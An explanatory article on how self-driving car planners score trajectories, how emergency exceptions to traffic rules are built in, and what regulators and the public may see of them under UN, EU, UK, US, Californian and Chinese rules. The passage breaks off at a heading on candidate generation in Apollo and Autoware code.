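# Inspecting the objectives of self-driving car planners and specifying their emergency exceptions

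## What a planner optimises and what counts as an emergency

An automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that do all of a car's driving while the system is operating. Its planner is the part that chooses the car's path and speed over the next several seconds. Most planners consider many possible motions and carry out the one that does best by some measure. That measure determines how the car trades a passenger's time against a cyclist's safety margin, and how strictly it obeys a traffic law when obeying it would cause harm. In some cars the measure is a formula written by engineers, while in others it exists only implicitly in the numbers inside a trained neural network.

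Human drivers break traffic rules in emergencies, and police and courts often excuse them. A self-driving car has only the exceptions its developers built in, so anyone who wants to predict what it will do in an emergency has to find out what its planner optimises.

### One decision, step by step

A delivery van has double-parked on a street with one lane in each direction and a solid centre line. The van fills most of the lane on its side, and a driverless car comes up behind it.

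The car's software first turns the output of its sensors into a list of objects with positions and speeds, together with lanes, signs and signals. This step, called perception, already involves judgement, because a parked van looks much like a van waiting in a queue. The next step is prediction, in which the software estimates, for example, that an oncoming car 80 metres away will probably keep going and that somebody may step out from in front of the van.

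The planner then assembles candidate trajectories, which are planned sequences of positions and speeds over time. One candidate stops behind the van, another steers around it, and there are many variants of each. *Waypoints Matter* (2026), a study of software that generates such candidates, allowed up to 4,000 of them over 60 metres of road. In *SparseDriveV2* (2026), a scorer then gives each candidate $\tau$ a number $s(\tau, o_t)$, where $o_t$ is the sensor data at that moment, and the car takes the candidate with the highest number.

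The plan covers about the next ten seconds (D'Amato, Dancel and colleagues, 2022, *Exceptional Driving Principles for Autonomous Vehicles*). The car follows only the first fraction of a second before a new plan, based on fresh sensor data, replaces it. The research planner described in *DRIFT* (Xing, Liu and colleagues, 2026) takes about 66 milliseconds for a full pass on a desktop graphics card, which would allow about fifteen plans a second.

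Sometimes none of the candidate trajectories is acceptable. *CoPlanner* (2025), which scores trajectories over eight seconds, tests the opening stretch of each one first. If every opening stretch scores zero, the software orders emergency braking for that cycle and tries again in the next.

### Weights and hard constraints

The formula by which a planner scores trajectories is its objective function. Engineers call it a cost function when lower is better. The planner in *A Framework for Ethical Decision-Making in Automated Vehicles through Human Reasons-based Supervision* (2025) has a cost function with four terms: the length of the path, its smoothness, its clearance from obstacles, and a charge for entering areas that traffic rules prohibit. A common general form is a weighted sum,

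$$J(\tau) = w_1 c_1(\tau) + w_2 c_2(\tau) + \dots + w_n c_n(\tau),$$

in which each $c_i$ measures one undesirable feature of the trajectory and each weight $w_i$ sets how much that feature counts against the others.

A hard constraint removes a trajectory from consideration whatever its score. D'Amato and colleagues give obeying traffic laws and avoiding collisions as examples of hard constraints, and a smooth ride as an example of a cost. Many rules can be treated as either. *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (Manas, Keser and Knoll, 2025) explains that engineers can enforce a rule directly if they can write it as an inequality, such as a minimum following distance, and can turn it into a penalty if the car may break it under some conditions.

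Suppose, for example, that the planner in the car behind the van gives delay a weight of 2, crossing the solid line 5 and discomfort 1.

| Candidate | Delay | Line crossing | Discomfort | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait behind the van | 1.0 | 0 | 0.1 | 2.1 |
| Cross the line and pass | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.3 | 5.7 |
| Squeeze past inside the lane | – | – | – | removed (hits the van) |

The car waits. If the engineers cut the weight on line crossing from 5 to 1, the cost of passing falls to 1.7 and the car pulls out. It does so at any weight below 1.4. At the original weight, the scene and the costs are the same at the next cycle, so the car keeps waiting until the van leaves, unless the formula includes a term that grows with the time already lost. If the engineers had made the solid line a hard constraint, the car would keep waiting even with that term.

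The law may not require a self-driving car to wait behind a double-parked vehicle. Where a traffic code bars drivers from the opposing lane except to avoid an obstruction, D'Amato and colleagues think a developer may count the parked vehicle as an obstruction and let the car cross when it is reasonably safe. An exception is a provision like this one, which lets the car depart from a rule under stated conditions. Developers can write an exception as a lower weight, as a condition on a constraint, or through a rulebook, which ranks rules by priority.

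### Planners without a formula

A learned planner makes its choices with a trained neural network instead of a formula that engineers wrote. Formulas are still used to train the network. *PlanWAM* (2026) uses two. The first measures how far the closest of the network's proposed trajectories is from a demonstrated one, and training reduces that distance. The second trains a scorer to predict the marks a simulator would give each proposal for avoiding collisions, staying on the drivable surface, time to collision, progress, driving in the right direction and comfort. On the road, the car uses what the network learned in training, which may or may not match what the formulas express.

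Xing and colleagues' network generates several proposals and merges them into one final trajectory, without scoring whole trajectories. It learned to do this by imitating expert driving, with a penalty for straying towards or over the edge of the drivable area. An inspector could not find out how many points the car had deducted for crossing the solid line, because the system never computes that number.

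Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, runs a learned planner on public roads. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes one large model that predicts what other road users will do and generates the car's trajectories. The company trains it partly by reinforcement learning, in which the model drives in simulation and receives rewards or penalties for what it does. A second model, the Critic, grades the driving. According to Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), it assesses safety, compliance with traffic law, smoothness in turns and braking comfort. Neither post gives the weight of each criterion.

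Waymo also runs a separate onboard layer that checks every proposed trajectory against physical limits and traffic laws and acts as a backstop when a trajectory fails the check. This resembles a set of hard constraints around a learned planner, but Waymo describes this layer as AI-based too, so an outsider cannot assume that it contains a readable list of conditions.

### Three ways to inspect an objective

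Inspecting a planner's objective can mean reading the manufacturer's stated rules, examining the code or network that scores trajectories, or inferring the objective from the car's behaviour. These methods can lead to different conclusions about the same car.

Waymo's stated rule is that its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where each vehicle halts and then goes in turn. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the fleet crossed more than 7,000 dark signals during a power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025. But the software sometimes requests a confirmation check before it proceeds, and the outage caused a spike in requests. A backlog formed, and some cars stood waiting while traffic built up around them. The stated rule would have led a reader to expect the crossings but not the backlog. A bystander watching one stranded car might have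 concluded that the fleet treats a dark light as a red one. Even a complete reading of the scoring code could have missed the problem, since the delay arose in the confirmation process.

The mismatch also has more general causes. A stated rule is a summary that leaves things out. Code shows how the planner scores a scene but not whether perception will describe the scene correctly. Training documents can also mislead. In *PlanWAM*, the training code records a failure wherever the simulator gives a trajectory half marks on collisions or driving direction, so the scorer learns a stricter standard than the simulator applies.

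Behaviour is the only evidence an outsider can gather without the company's help, and it usually fits several objectives. The car that waits behind the van might have any line-crossing weight above 1.4 or a hard constraint against crossing. It might also have misclassified the van as the end of a queue, in which case its rule on solid lines didn't affect what it did. After the blackout, a commentary from Stanford CIS, the Center for Internet and Society at Stanford Law School, urged Waymo to be "much more forthcoming" about that incident and others.

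### Kinds of emergency

"Emergency" covers at least four situations, and they put quite different demands on a planner.

An imminent collision begins and ends within the planning horizon, and the car's own sensors detect it. D'Amato and colleagues imagine a pedestrian stepping out on a two-lane road with a double yellow line. The car would hit the pedestrian even if it braked fully in its lane, but would miss them if it swerved over the line. They would permit the swerve if the opposite lane is empty, but not if swerving would endanger someone there. Because the planner computes only as far as its horizon, they also require the trajectory to end with the car back within the traffic code or in a safe state. Otherwise the planner could pick a manoeuvre that leads to another crash just beyond that horizon.

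An emergency outside the car, such as a fire, a police operation or an ambulance call, lasts for minutes, and a planner may not be able to recognise it from the road geometry alone. Waymo gives the example of a burning vehicle ahead where the lanes are clear. A planner that scored only clearance and progress would drive past the flames, so Waymo uses a vision-language model, trained on images and text, to signal that the car should turn around or take another route. In July 2026 the US vehicle safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, told developers that emergency scenes are not rare "edge cases", after it had tracked a series of incidents in which driverless cars got in the way of ambulances and fire crews.

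A medical crisis or an attack involving the passenger is even harder for the planner to detect. Its cost function may include the passenger's comfort, measured by acceleration and jerk, but a heart attack changes neither, so somebody or something has to report it to the ADS. Human drivers who speed to a hospital can sometimes plead necessity, the defence that breaking the law was the only reasonable way to avoid a greater harm. D'Amato and colleagues cite a California case like this, but the exception they propose for automated cars applies only to imminent collisions.

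Infrastructure failures, such as traffic lights going out, affect many cars at once. A pause that is harmless in one car can jam a district when hundreds of cars pause together, and testing a single vehicle will not reveal this.

Most public debate concerns a fifth case, the unavoidable collision in which the car must choose whom to hit. The case comes from the trolley problem, and the MIT Moral Machine project made it famous by asking people which of two groups a car should spare. D'Amato and colleagues say that such dilemmas are uncommon in practice, and that cars can neither tell people apart in the detail these scenarios assume nor predict the outcome of a collision several seconds ahead. They argue that a car must not avoid one collision by breaching its duty of care to somebody else, so it has no need to calculate the worth of the people involved.

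### The minimal risk condition, and when stopping is wrong

When a driverless car cannot carry on, it tries to reach a minimal risk condition. SAE International's *J3016* (2021), the standard vocabulary for driving automation, defines this as a "stable, stopped condition" that reduces the risk of a crash when a trip cannot or should not continue. The definition does not specify where the car must stop, so it may stop in its current path, leave the active lane first, or return to its depot. ISO's *Intelligent transport systems* (2024) sets minimum requirements for the two simplest manoeuvres, the straight stop and the in-lane stop, both of which leave the car in traffic. The UN rules of 2026 use the term "mitigated risk condition". GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, a summary of proposed guidance on those rules, gives examples that range from stopping in the lane to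 stopping in the nearest parking spot.

Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor writing for Stanford CIS (2022), objects that this is nearly circular. If the minimal risk condition is whatever stop a given system can manage, then every system that can stop achieves it. Smith would separate the attainable condition, which this particular ADS can reach, from the expected condition, which a sound ADS should reach given the vehicle and the road. If a driveshaft breaks in heavy traffic, stopping in the lane satisfies both. If a collision with a deer knocks out the sensors and the car can no longer detect whether its path to the shoulder is clear, stopping in the lane may be the best it can do, but the ADS has still failed to reach the expected condition. Smith admits that it is hard to separate the ADS from the rest of the vehicle, since a brake actuator could count as part of either. Even so, the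 distinction gives an outsider a standard that is no lower for a worse system.

Smith had earlier proposed a hierarchy of stopping places that ran from an active lane, through shoulders and parking lots, to the front of a hospital emergency department. Stopping on a wide shoulder is a poor result for a passenger in cardiac arrest, and a car that only brakes in its lane will hit the pedestrian on the two-lane road. A car that stops across an ambulance's path lowers its own risk of a crash but raises the risk to the patient. A planner that scores only its own next ten seconds will tend to miss that kind of harm, because it falls on other people and often comes later.

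Yet stopping is the usual response to uncertainty, as Fortune's *What happened when Waymo robotaxis met a San Francisco blackout* (2025) notes. When a third of the city lost power, Waymo cars halted where they were or pulled over with hazard lights on, and some blocked intersections. The article reports that the company suspended its service until Sunday evening, and quotes the safety researcher Philip Koopman's concern at the scale of the disruption.

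Official records may not capture stops like these. SAE International's *ADS* (2026), a proposal on the reporting annex to the UN rules, notes that if a car achieves a mitigated risk condition in an unsafe place, the text does not require this to be reported as a failure to achieve one. The regulation does not define an unsafe place.

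## What regulators and the public are entitled to see

Developers do not have to publish their planner's objective function under the new UN vehicle rules or the law of the EU, Britain, the United States or California. Regulators are entitled to more than the public is, but they mostly receive a safety argument with supporting evidence, and seldom the formula or network that picks the trajectories.

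### The safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), a legal summary of the UN rules, divides a safety case into claims, arguments and supporting evidence.

The developer of the car behind the double-parked van might claim that it crosses a solid line only when it can get back before it meets oncoming traffic. The developer's argument has to tie that claim to measurable quantities. If the pass takes 6 seconds at 8 metres per second and oncoming cars travel at 14, the two vehicles together cover 6 × (8 + 14) = 132 metres while the car is in the wrong lane. The developer therefore needs evidence that the sensors reliably detect an oncoming car beyond 132 metres and that the planner rejects the pass when one is closer than that. An assessor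 can then challenge the assumptions. If some drivers on that street drive at 20 metres per second, the distance rises to 168 metres, and the sensor evidence may no longer be good enough.

An assessor who works through this learns a lot about the exception without seeing any of the planner's weights. The assessor does not learn how the planner trades off delay against line crossing once the road is clear, unless the developer makes a claim about that too.

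Under older vehicle rules, a laboratory tests brakes for approval by pressing the pedal at a set speed and measuring the stopping distance. The UN rules for automated driving rely more on the safety case, the manufacturer's safety management and monitoring after sale than on strict test methods with pass/fail criteria. Japan's delegate explained this approach in March 2026, according to a summary in *Automated Driving Systems : Proposal for a new UN Regulation* (2026), a record kept by GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle regulation.

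The change makes sense because a fixed test covers only the scenes its designers thought of, and a developer can tune a planner to pass it. Software also changes after approval. Code review is of limited use for "end-to-end" systems, where one AI model does everything from perception to decision. According to GlobalAutoRegs (2026), Japan said in an October 2026 paper that outsiders have little view into how such a model decides, that its behaviour can be hard to reproduce, and that investigators may struggle to find the root cause of an accident. Someone who read every line of the code would learn the network's structure but still couldn't predict what it does at a dark traffic light.

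The weakness of a safety case is that the developer both writes it and chooses how to measure safety. The UN rules require an ADS to be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver, but draft guidance summarised by GlobalAutoRegs leaves manufacturers to explain how they determine and apply that standard, with no approach presumed better than another. One developer might compare crash rates with human averages while another models an ideal driver's reactions, and the two results would not be comparable. Much therefore depends on how closely the assessor examines the case. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's reading of the draft, notes that authorities may call for demonstrations, audits or more tests.

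### The UN rules

On 24 June 2026 the UN's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations voted for two texts on automated driving. Regulation No. 185 belongs to a 1958 agreement, under which a government authority approves a type of vehicle and other member countries recognise the approval. Global Technical Regulation (GTR) No. 26 belongs to a 1998 agreement, which also includes countries that do not approve vehicles before sale, such as the United States. Inside Global Tech explains that a type approval authority reviews the safety case under Regulation 185, while a designated assessor may review it under the GTR.

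Regulation 185 is still a draft in early December 2026, although *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (UN News, 2026) reported the vote as the approval of the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving. The United Nations (2026) issued a depositary notice on 30 July that gives the treaty's members six months to object. Unless more than one-fifth of them do, the regulation will count as adopted and enter into force when that period ends in late January 2027.

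The GTR does not bind anyone directly. *Notice and Request for Comment; Proposal for a New United Nations Global* (2026), from the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), explains that each member is expected to start a process for adopting some or all of a GTR into national law. A member that cannot do so gives the forum its reasons in writing. The US vote in favour therefore has not given any American official the right to see a safety case.

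Two law firms' summaries of the UN regulation, Inside Global Tech and Shoosmiths' *UN Automated Driving Regulation*, describe a duty to comply with traffic law and a duty to avoid collisions. These duties conflict when the car can avoid hitting a pedestrian only by swerving over the double yellow line. A developer that wants its car to swerve should check whether this is permitted by the regulation's text, published as ECE/TRANS/WP.29/2026/137, and by the traffic code of each country where the car will drive. The developer then has to justify the exception in its safety case. The regulation also addresses cars that stop too readily, in paragraph 6.1.2.3 on unreasonable disruption to traffic. In spring 2026, the experts were still revising their guidance on what that means (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026).

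The assessor's file contains more than the argument itself. According to GlobalAutoRegs, manufacturers must run a safety management system, which is the company's own procedures for finding and controlling risks, and must validate the ADS in simulation, on a track and on real roads. Two more duties continue after approval, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*. Manufacturers must report critical and significant occurrences to the authority, and every vehicle must carry a data storage system that records safety-relevant performance. A GTR amendment proposed in May 2026, listed by GlobalAutoRegs, would set visual recording to run from 7 seconds before an event to 7 seconds after it. That interval would usually capture a swerve but miss most of a twenty-minute wait at a dark signal, and images alone do not show which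 alternatives the planner rejected.

In January 2026 Switzerland asked whether the draft's provisions on the competence of approval authorities would also apply to countries that only receive vehicles approved elsewhere. The British delegate answered that they apply only to the authorities that grant approvals. A city could therefore have many cars on its streets whose safety case only a foreign authority has examined in depth.

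Several of the rules that matter most to an inspector are unfinished. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026) lists March 2027 for possible adoption of the official guidance. GlobalAutoRegs also collected two British papers from October 2026. One lists drafting faults, including "limited confidentiality scope", and the other identifies requirements with no matching provision for assessing them. The European Commission proposed confidentiality rules for monitoring data and a recovery plan for fleet-wide failures like the one in San Francisco.

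The Netherlands has suggested regulating AI through a company's processes for managing data, developing models and controlling changes. According to GlobalAutoRegs (2026), the proposal would not require AI tests for each product or new approval for each model update. This would spare authorities an unmanageable workload, since developers retrain networks often. But the planner on the road could then have a different implicit objective from the one the assessor examined, and only the company's internal controls could catch the change.

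### The European Union

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) already sets binding rules for how authorities in the EU approve the ADS of fully automated vehicles. The current consolidated version dates from 24 March 2026 and follows an amendment that the European Commission (2026) signed on 3 March. The clauses described next come from the 2022 text, so anyone relying on one should check it against the consolidated version.

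The manufacturer gives the approval authority a formal package of documents. It keeps more sensitive material, including analysis it regards as intellectual property, but must open that material for inspection during the assessment, for example at its engineering offices. This arrangement is older than self-driving cars, and it lets an official check a confidential analysis without creating a government copy that a journalist or competitor could later request. The official can ask how the planner ranks its options, but the public does not get the answer and is usually not told whether anyone asked.

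The regulation also restricts what the objective may contain. Where some risk to human life is unavoidable, the ADS may not weigh people by their personal characteristics, a ban that German law also contains. It may not rank the lives of people outside the vehicle below those of people inside, either.

These rules concern weights, so they are hard to enforce without seeing the planner's weights. If the planner has a written cost function, an assessor can look for separate injury terms for passengers and pedestrians and compare them. Checking the ban on personal characteristics may be simpler, because a planner that never receives an estimate of somebody's age can't use it directly. But if a learned planner takes in raw camera images, the assessor can't tell from the list of inputs whether it is using such characteristics. The remaining option is to run paired simulations that differ only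 in who is standing in the road and check whether the trajectory changes.

After approval, manufacturers must report specified data from vehicles in use. The European Commission names the type-approval authorities as the recipients.

### The United Kingdom

The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 creates a British authorisation scheme, which the government has aimed to have fully in force in the second half of 2027. To qualify, a vehicle must be capable of travelling autonomously, safely and legally. The act defines "legally" as travelling with an acceptably low risk of committing a traffic infraction. A car that very occasionally breaks a rule could therefore still qualify, but the definition doesn't establish which reasons for breaking one are good.

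When officials judge whether a vehicle drives "safely", they must have regard to a statement of safety principles. Ministers must write these principles so that authorised vehicles are at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. The Department for Transport called for evidence on the principles in summer 2025. Much of what a British developer has to prove will depend on how the final statement treats justified departures from traffic rules.

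The act has stronger rules on honesty towards officials than on publication. A company is responsible for how each authorised vehicle drives, and it can commit a criminal offence by giving the authorities false safety information or withholding safety information from them. The public gets information through the government, which must report on how authorised vehicles perform in general, but the act doesn't entitle a pedestrian to learn a planner's objective.

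### The United States

In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and no federal official approves a car before sale. No federal standard yet covers how an automated driving system drives. A robotaxi that keeps its steering wheel and pedals and meets the existing equipment standards can therefore go on the road without its developer showing federal regulators a safety case.

A vehicle that cannot meet those standards, perhaps because it has no manual controls, needs an exemption. NHTSA's *Interim Part 555 Guidance and Enhanced Application Instructions* (2026) lists the information the agency would like from companies that apply to sell such vehicles or run them commercially. It suggests, among other things, that applicants summarise how they identify the relevant traffic laws, how they monitor compliance, and "any conditions under which the ADS may allow the vehicle to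 violate traffic laws".

The agency also suggests that applicants describe their safety case, including its metrics, thresholds and validation methods, and the results of any outside assessment. It would like to know the hardest braking the ADS can command and the manoeuvres the car uses to reach a minimal risk condition. It does not ask for source code, weights or training data. If another company developed the ADS, the applicant should explain in detail how it can vouch for the system. This is a fair request, because a carmaker may be unable to inspect a planner it has bought.

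These suggestions have no legal force. An applicant may leave the item on traffic violations blank, but knowingly giving a false answer is a crime. The applicant would have some reason to answer, because NHTSA can grant an exemption only if it finds that doing so is in the public interest, and it expects better-supported applications to be more successful.

The answers go into a public docket, where anyone can read and comment on them, except for the parts the company marks as confidential business information. Under NHTSA's *AV Framework Updates and Request for Comments on Interim Guidance* (2026), anyone who wants part of a comment on the guidance kept confidential sends a complete version with the confidential passages in brackets, a redacted version for the public, and a formal request with supporting reasons. For applications, NHTSA treats the marked material as confidential until someone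 forces a decision, for instance through a freedom of information request. The public may therefore learn that a car has conditions for breaking traffic laws without being able to see what they are.

Exemptions are also capped at 2,500 vehicles a year, except for small manufacturers in financial hardship. NHTSA can attach operating terms to an exemption it has granted. It intends to update these terms as the ADS develops and to place them in the docket each time. Any interested person may petition to change or end the exemption.

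For vehicles outside this process, crash reports are the main federal source of information. Developers must report certain crashes to NHTSA, which publishes the reports on its website, but a car that blocks an intersection without hitting anything generates no crash report. NHTSA received reports of 517 alleged crashes involving an ADS from June 2025 to the end of that year. By July 2026, its follow-up with companies, including those that sell driver-assistance systems, had contributed to seven formal investigations and prompted seven recalls. In an investigation, NHTSA can compel a company to produce records, so it can learn much more about a planner after something has gone wrong than before.

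NHTSA (2025) proposed asking for more through a voluntary programme, AV STEP, in which participants would submit independent assessments of their safety processes, including safety cases, and report periodically. Auto Innovators (2025), the carmakers' trade association, replied that it needed to know who would count as an acceptable independent assessor, what evidence would be enough, and how the programme could fit with self-certification. NHTSA did not include AV STEP in its July 2026 list of main activities. An older scheme invites developers to publish safety self-assessments, which NHTSA's *Supporting Statements Part A VSSA* describes as voluntary disclosures.

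In March 2026 NHTSA began work on performance requirements for ADS. Federal law requires a safety standard to be practicable and stated in objective terms, with test procedures that let a manufacturer make sure its vehicle complies. The UN approach is hard to reconcile with this, because whether a developer "presents a convincing argument that its exceptions are safe" depends on who is reading, unlike an objective requirement such as "stops within 40 metres from 60 km/h". The agency could require a safety case with specified contents, or it could define measurable behaviour in a set of emergency scenes. The second option would revive the old objection to fixed tests, since developers would have a strong reason to train for those scenes in particular.

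### California and China

American states control who may operate on their roads. In California, a company needs a deployment permit from the Department of Motor Vehicles before it can offer driverless cars to the public. The state's rules, as first adopted in 2018, require the applicant to describe where and under what conditions the car will drive, summarise its testing, and supply a plan for dealing with police and other emergency workers. The vehicle must carry a recorder that captures at least the 30 seconds before a collision.

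The applicant also certifies that its technology is designed to obey the vehicle code, except when departing from it is necessary to enhance the safety of the occupants or other road users. Few other parts of permit law state an emergency exception explicitly. The exception is very broad, because the applicant doesn't have to list when its planner will use it, and "enhance the safety" could cover anything from swerving around a child to edging over a line for slightly more clearance. California has since been revising these rules, so applicants have to work from the current text.

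China puts more weight on detailed tests. GlobalAutoRegs (2025) summarises a Chinese method for checking compliance with traffic rules, which starts from the principle that an ADS follows the same rules as a human driver. The method covers 12 core driving tasks with 398 evaluation criteria and combines simulation, closed-site testing and driving on real roads. China's delegate told the UN experts in January 2026 that the national regulation builds on the draft GTR and adds more detailed provisions. These criteria give an assessor far more to hold a developer to than a general duty to obey the law. But if a criterion counts any crossing of a solid line as a failure, a planner that makes a sensible exception to pass a stopped van will score worse than one that stays behind it indefinitely.

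### Who can see what

In the table below, "neither" means that developers have no routine duty to hand the material over.

| Material | UN and EU approval | US exemption application | US vehicle needing no exemption | California permit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated rules and exceptions | Regulator | Both, after redaction, if the applicant answers | Neither | Regulator, as a general certification |
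| Source code | Neither | Neither | Neither | Neither |
| Weights | Neither | Neither | Neither | Neither |
| Training data | Neither | Neither | Neither | Neither |
| Test results | Regulator | Both, after redaction | Neither | Regulator, in summary |
| Driving logs | Regulator, for reportable events | Both, as crash reports | Both, as crash reports | Both, as collision reports |

The three rows marked "neither" are not absolute. An EU assessor can ask to inspect confidential analysis on site, and NHTSA can demand documents once it investigates, but each has to know what to ask for. The table omits the UK because regulations under the 2024 act have to determine what applicants submit, and China because its published test method does not specify who may see a developer's files.

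### The dispute over disclosure

Developers' first argument against disclosure is that their planners are trade secrets. They spend years tuning a planner, and a rival who obtained the result could skip much of that work. Waymo made this argument in court in January 2022, when it sued the California Department of Motor Vehicles to stop the release of parts of its permit application, which someone had sought through a public records request. The disputed passages were mostly prose and included how the company's cars handle certain driving conditions and how it deals with collisions, which is close to what the public would want to know about emergencies. A judge in Sacramento sided with Waymo the following month.

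Companies can also withhold information from each other. Britain's approval agency has looked at letting suppliers get approval for an ADS as a separate unit that carmakers could then install. According to GlobalAutoRegs's summary, the agency's October 2026 paper lists potential withholding of information as one of the difficulties. The carmaker dealing with the regulator might then know little more about the planner than the regulator does.

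Security is a more specific worry, because an exception lets the car do something it normally refuses to do, and anyone who knows the exact trigger can try to fake it. If a car will cross a red light to make way for a siren above a certain loudness, someone with a loudspeaker could send it into the junction. Ordinary road users might also exploit a published objective. For example, drivers who knew exactly how small a gap makes the car yield could routinely cut in front of it.

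One reason to disclose a planner's objective is that the people it puts at risk never agreed to it. A cyclist's safety margin may depend on a weight in that objective, though the cyclist never accepted any terms of service. Human drivers don't publish their priorities either, but each drives only one car and can be questioned in court about a particular decision. A single planner may control thousands of cars and repeat a poor trade-off whenever the same scene occurs. Secrecy also makes it hard to tell whether an exception is justified or merely convenient for the company. A company under commercial pressure might loosen the rule on double-parked vans to shorten trips and claim the change was for safety, and no outsider could show otherwise.

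Publishing the weights would settle less of this than either side tends to assume. Suppose that engineers start to measure line crossing in centimetres instead of metres. Each measurement $c$ becomes a hundred times larger, so they divide the weight $w$ by a hundred, and

$$w \, c = \frac{w}{100} \times 100c.$$

The car drives exactly as before, although the published weight has fallen by 99%. Readers can interpret a weight only if they know the definition of what it multiplies and the other terms in the formula. In the van example, the informative figure was the threshold of 1.4 below which the car pulled out, and that threshold held for only one scene.

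Evidence of what a car does in exceptional situations is often more useful than access to its code. It applies equally to written formulas and to learned planners. It also covers failures outside the planner, such as the backlog of confirmation requests in San Francisco, and a company can release it without revealing how the software works. Crashes are too rare to supply enough of this evidence, so the European Commission has studied earlier signs of danger, using a set of American driving records with 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. GlobalAutoRegs reports that following distance scored 0.883 at separating crashes from normal driving and time to collision scored 0.832, on a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. An authority could track these indicators across a fleet without knowing the planner's objective. But they are little help in judging whether a car was right to break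 a rule, because a justified swerve also produces a short time to collision.

Behavioural evidence fails when software behaves differently under test. Volkswagen's diesel cars passed laboratory emissions tests for years because their software recognised the test and turned the pollution controls up. Measurements on real roads gave the first public sign of the problem, which supports the case for observing behaviour in varied conditions, but investigators had to examine the software to establish what it was doing. Regulators should therefore routinely use evidence of behaviour in rare scenes, including scenes the developer did not choose, and should have the power to inspect code and training records when that behaviour conflicts with the company's account.

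### A public statement of exceptions

There is a modest proposal that would give the public something useful without exposing code. For each traffic rule that its cars may break, a developer would publish a short statement in ordinary language. It would name the rule, the conditions for departing from it, the limits on what the car may then do, and whether a person has to approve. For the van, it might read:

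> Our cars may cross a solid centre line to pass a stationary vehicle that blocks the lane. They do so only when they can see that the opposite lane is clear for the whole manoeuvre, and they return to their lane as soon as they have passed. They do not need permission from our staff. This rule has applied since the software release of 3 November.

A police officer or a local council could use a statement like this and notice when a car departed from it. The statement contains no weights, and it can omit the exact figures that would help somebody fake a trigger, as long as the regulator has those figures. The date matters because a retrained planner may behave differently, and a reader needs to know which statement was in force on the day of an incident.

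NHTSA already asks exemption applicants under what conditions their vehicles would violate traffic laws, which covers most of what the proposal would have companies disclose. The proposal would extend the question to every driverless fleet, require an answer, and bar companies from redacting the conditions altogether.

Developers have reason to resist publishing a list of intended traffic violations, because it could be used against them in a lawsuit and a prosecutor might read it as an admission. Lawmakers could reduce that risk by treating an accurate statement as evidence of care, or at least by not treating it as a confession. Learned planners pose a harder problem because their developers may not know all the conditions under which the network will break a traffic rule. These developers could truthfully describe only the limits that a separate safety layer enforces and the behaviour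 they have seen in testing. Their statement should distinguish the two, because a limit enforced in software supports a firmer promise than behaviour seen only in testing.

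## Reading an objective function that is written down

If a planner scores trajectories by a written formula, someone with the code can check what its developer says about exceptions. Outsiders rarely get the code of a commercial fleet, but the code of two large driving systems, Baidu's Apollo and the Autoware Foundation's Autoware, is public. Baidu's robotaxis may run something different from the public release, but the two public systems still show where the parts of an objective usually sit and how easily a reader can miss one.

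An auditor should read the hard constraints first, then the code that generates candidate trajectories. The auditor should then read any gates, which are factors that multiply the whole score, followed by the weights with their units, and finally any overrides outside the planner. The weights come this late, even though they look like a list of priorities, because a weight has no effect on a trajectory that a constraint has removed or that the software never generated, and a gate can outweigh it.

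The auditor also has to find out which version the car runs. Autoware's *Planning component design* describes Autoware 2.0 as having a generator that proposes trajectories and a selector that picks one. The default generator follows written rules, but one launch setting replaces it with the Diffusion Planner, a neural network that has no written formula. The newest version of that network is v5.0, according to its download page, Autoware's *Diffusion Planner*. Much of the public explanation of Apollo covers older releases such as 6.0, so the Apollo file names and values below are a guide to where to look, and the current code may differ.

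### Hard constraints

Apollo applies traffic rules before it plans a trajectory, according to *路径边界决策*, a guide to the path-boundary code in release 6.0. A configuration file lists the rules, which cover crosswalks, stop signs, traffic lights and areas the car must keep clear. Apollo's *Class Architecture and Overview* says the planner sends an emergency-stop signal when, for example, the car cannot obey the traffic rules. Apollo therefore stops the car by default when it cannot obey a rule, and a developer who wants an exception has to add one.

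Autoware puts each traffic rule in a module that the car's operator can switch on or off. The default preset switches on the modules for crosswalks, traffic lights, stop lines and no-stopping areas such as the exit of a fire station. It leaves off the modules for roundabouts and speed bumps, and the one that slows the car where a building might hide a pedestrian. An auditor who found the roundabout module in the code but didn't check the preset would wrongly conclude that the car applies that rule.

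Some constraints are in the map. Autoware's *Lane Change design* allows the car to change lanes only where the map records a marking that permits it, such as a dashed line, so a solid line rules out the manoeuvre before any scoring. According to Autoware's *Category lane*, whoever draws the map also sets lane-change permission and one-way direction. A mistake there changes how the car drives without any change to the code. Passing the double-parked van also depends on the `use_lane_type` setting, which determines which adjacent lanes the obstacle-avoidance module may enter.

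Numerical limits can have odd effects in an emergency. Autoware's *Trajectory safety filter* can remove trajectories that leave every mapped lane within 3 seconds, have a time to collision below 2 seconds, or brake harder than 5 metres per second squared. From 60 km/h, a car needs about 28 metres to stop if it brakes at 5 metres per second squared, and about 17 metres if it brakes at 8. With a child 20 metres ahead, the filter would discard the harder stop and leave the harder braking to a separate emergency brake. The lane check would also reject a swerve onto the verge but allow one into the oncoming lane, which is mapped.

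These limits apply only if somebody turns them on. According to Autoware's *Trajectory Selector*, the software removes a trajectory only if it fails a filter named in the `filter_names` setting. That list is empty by default, according to the safety filter's documentation.

### Candidate generation

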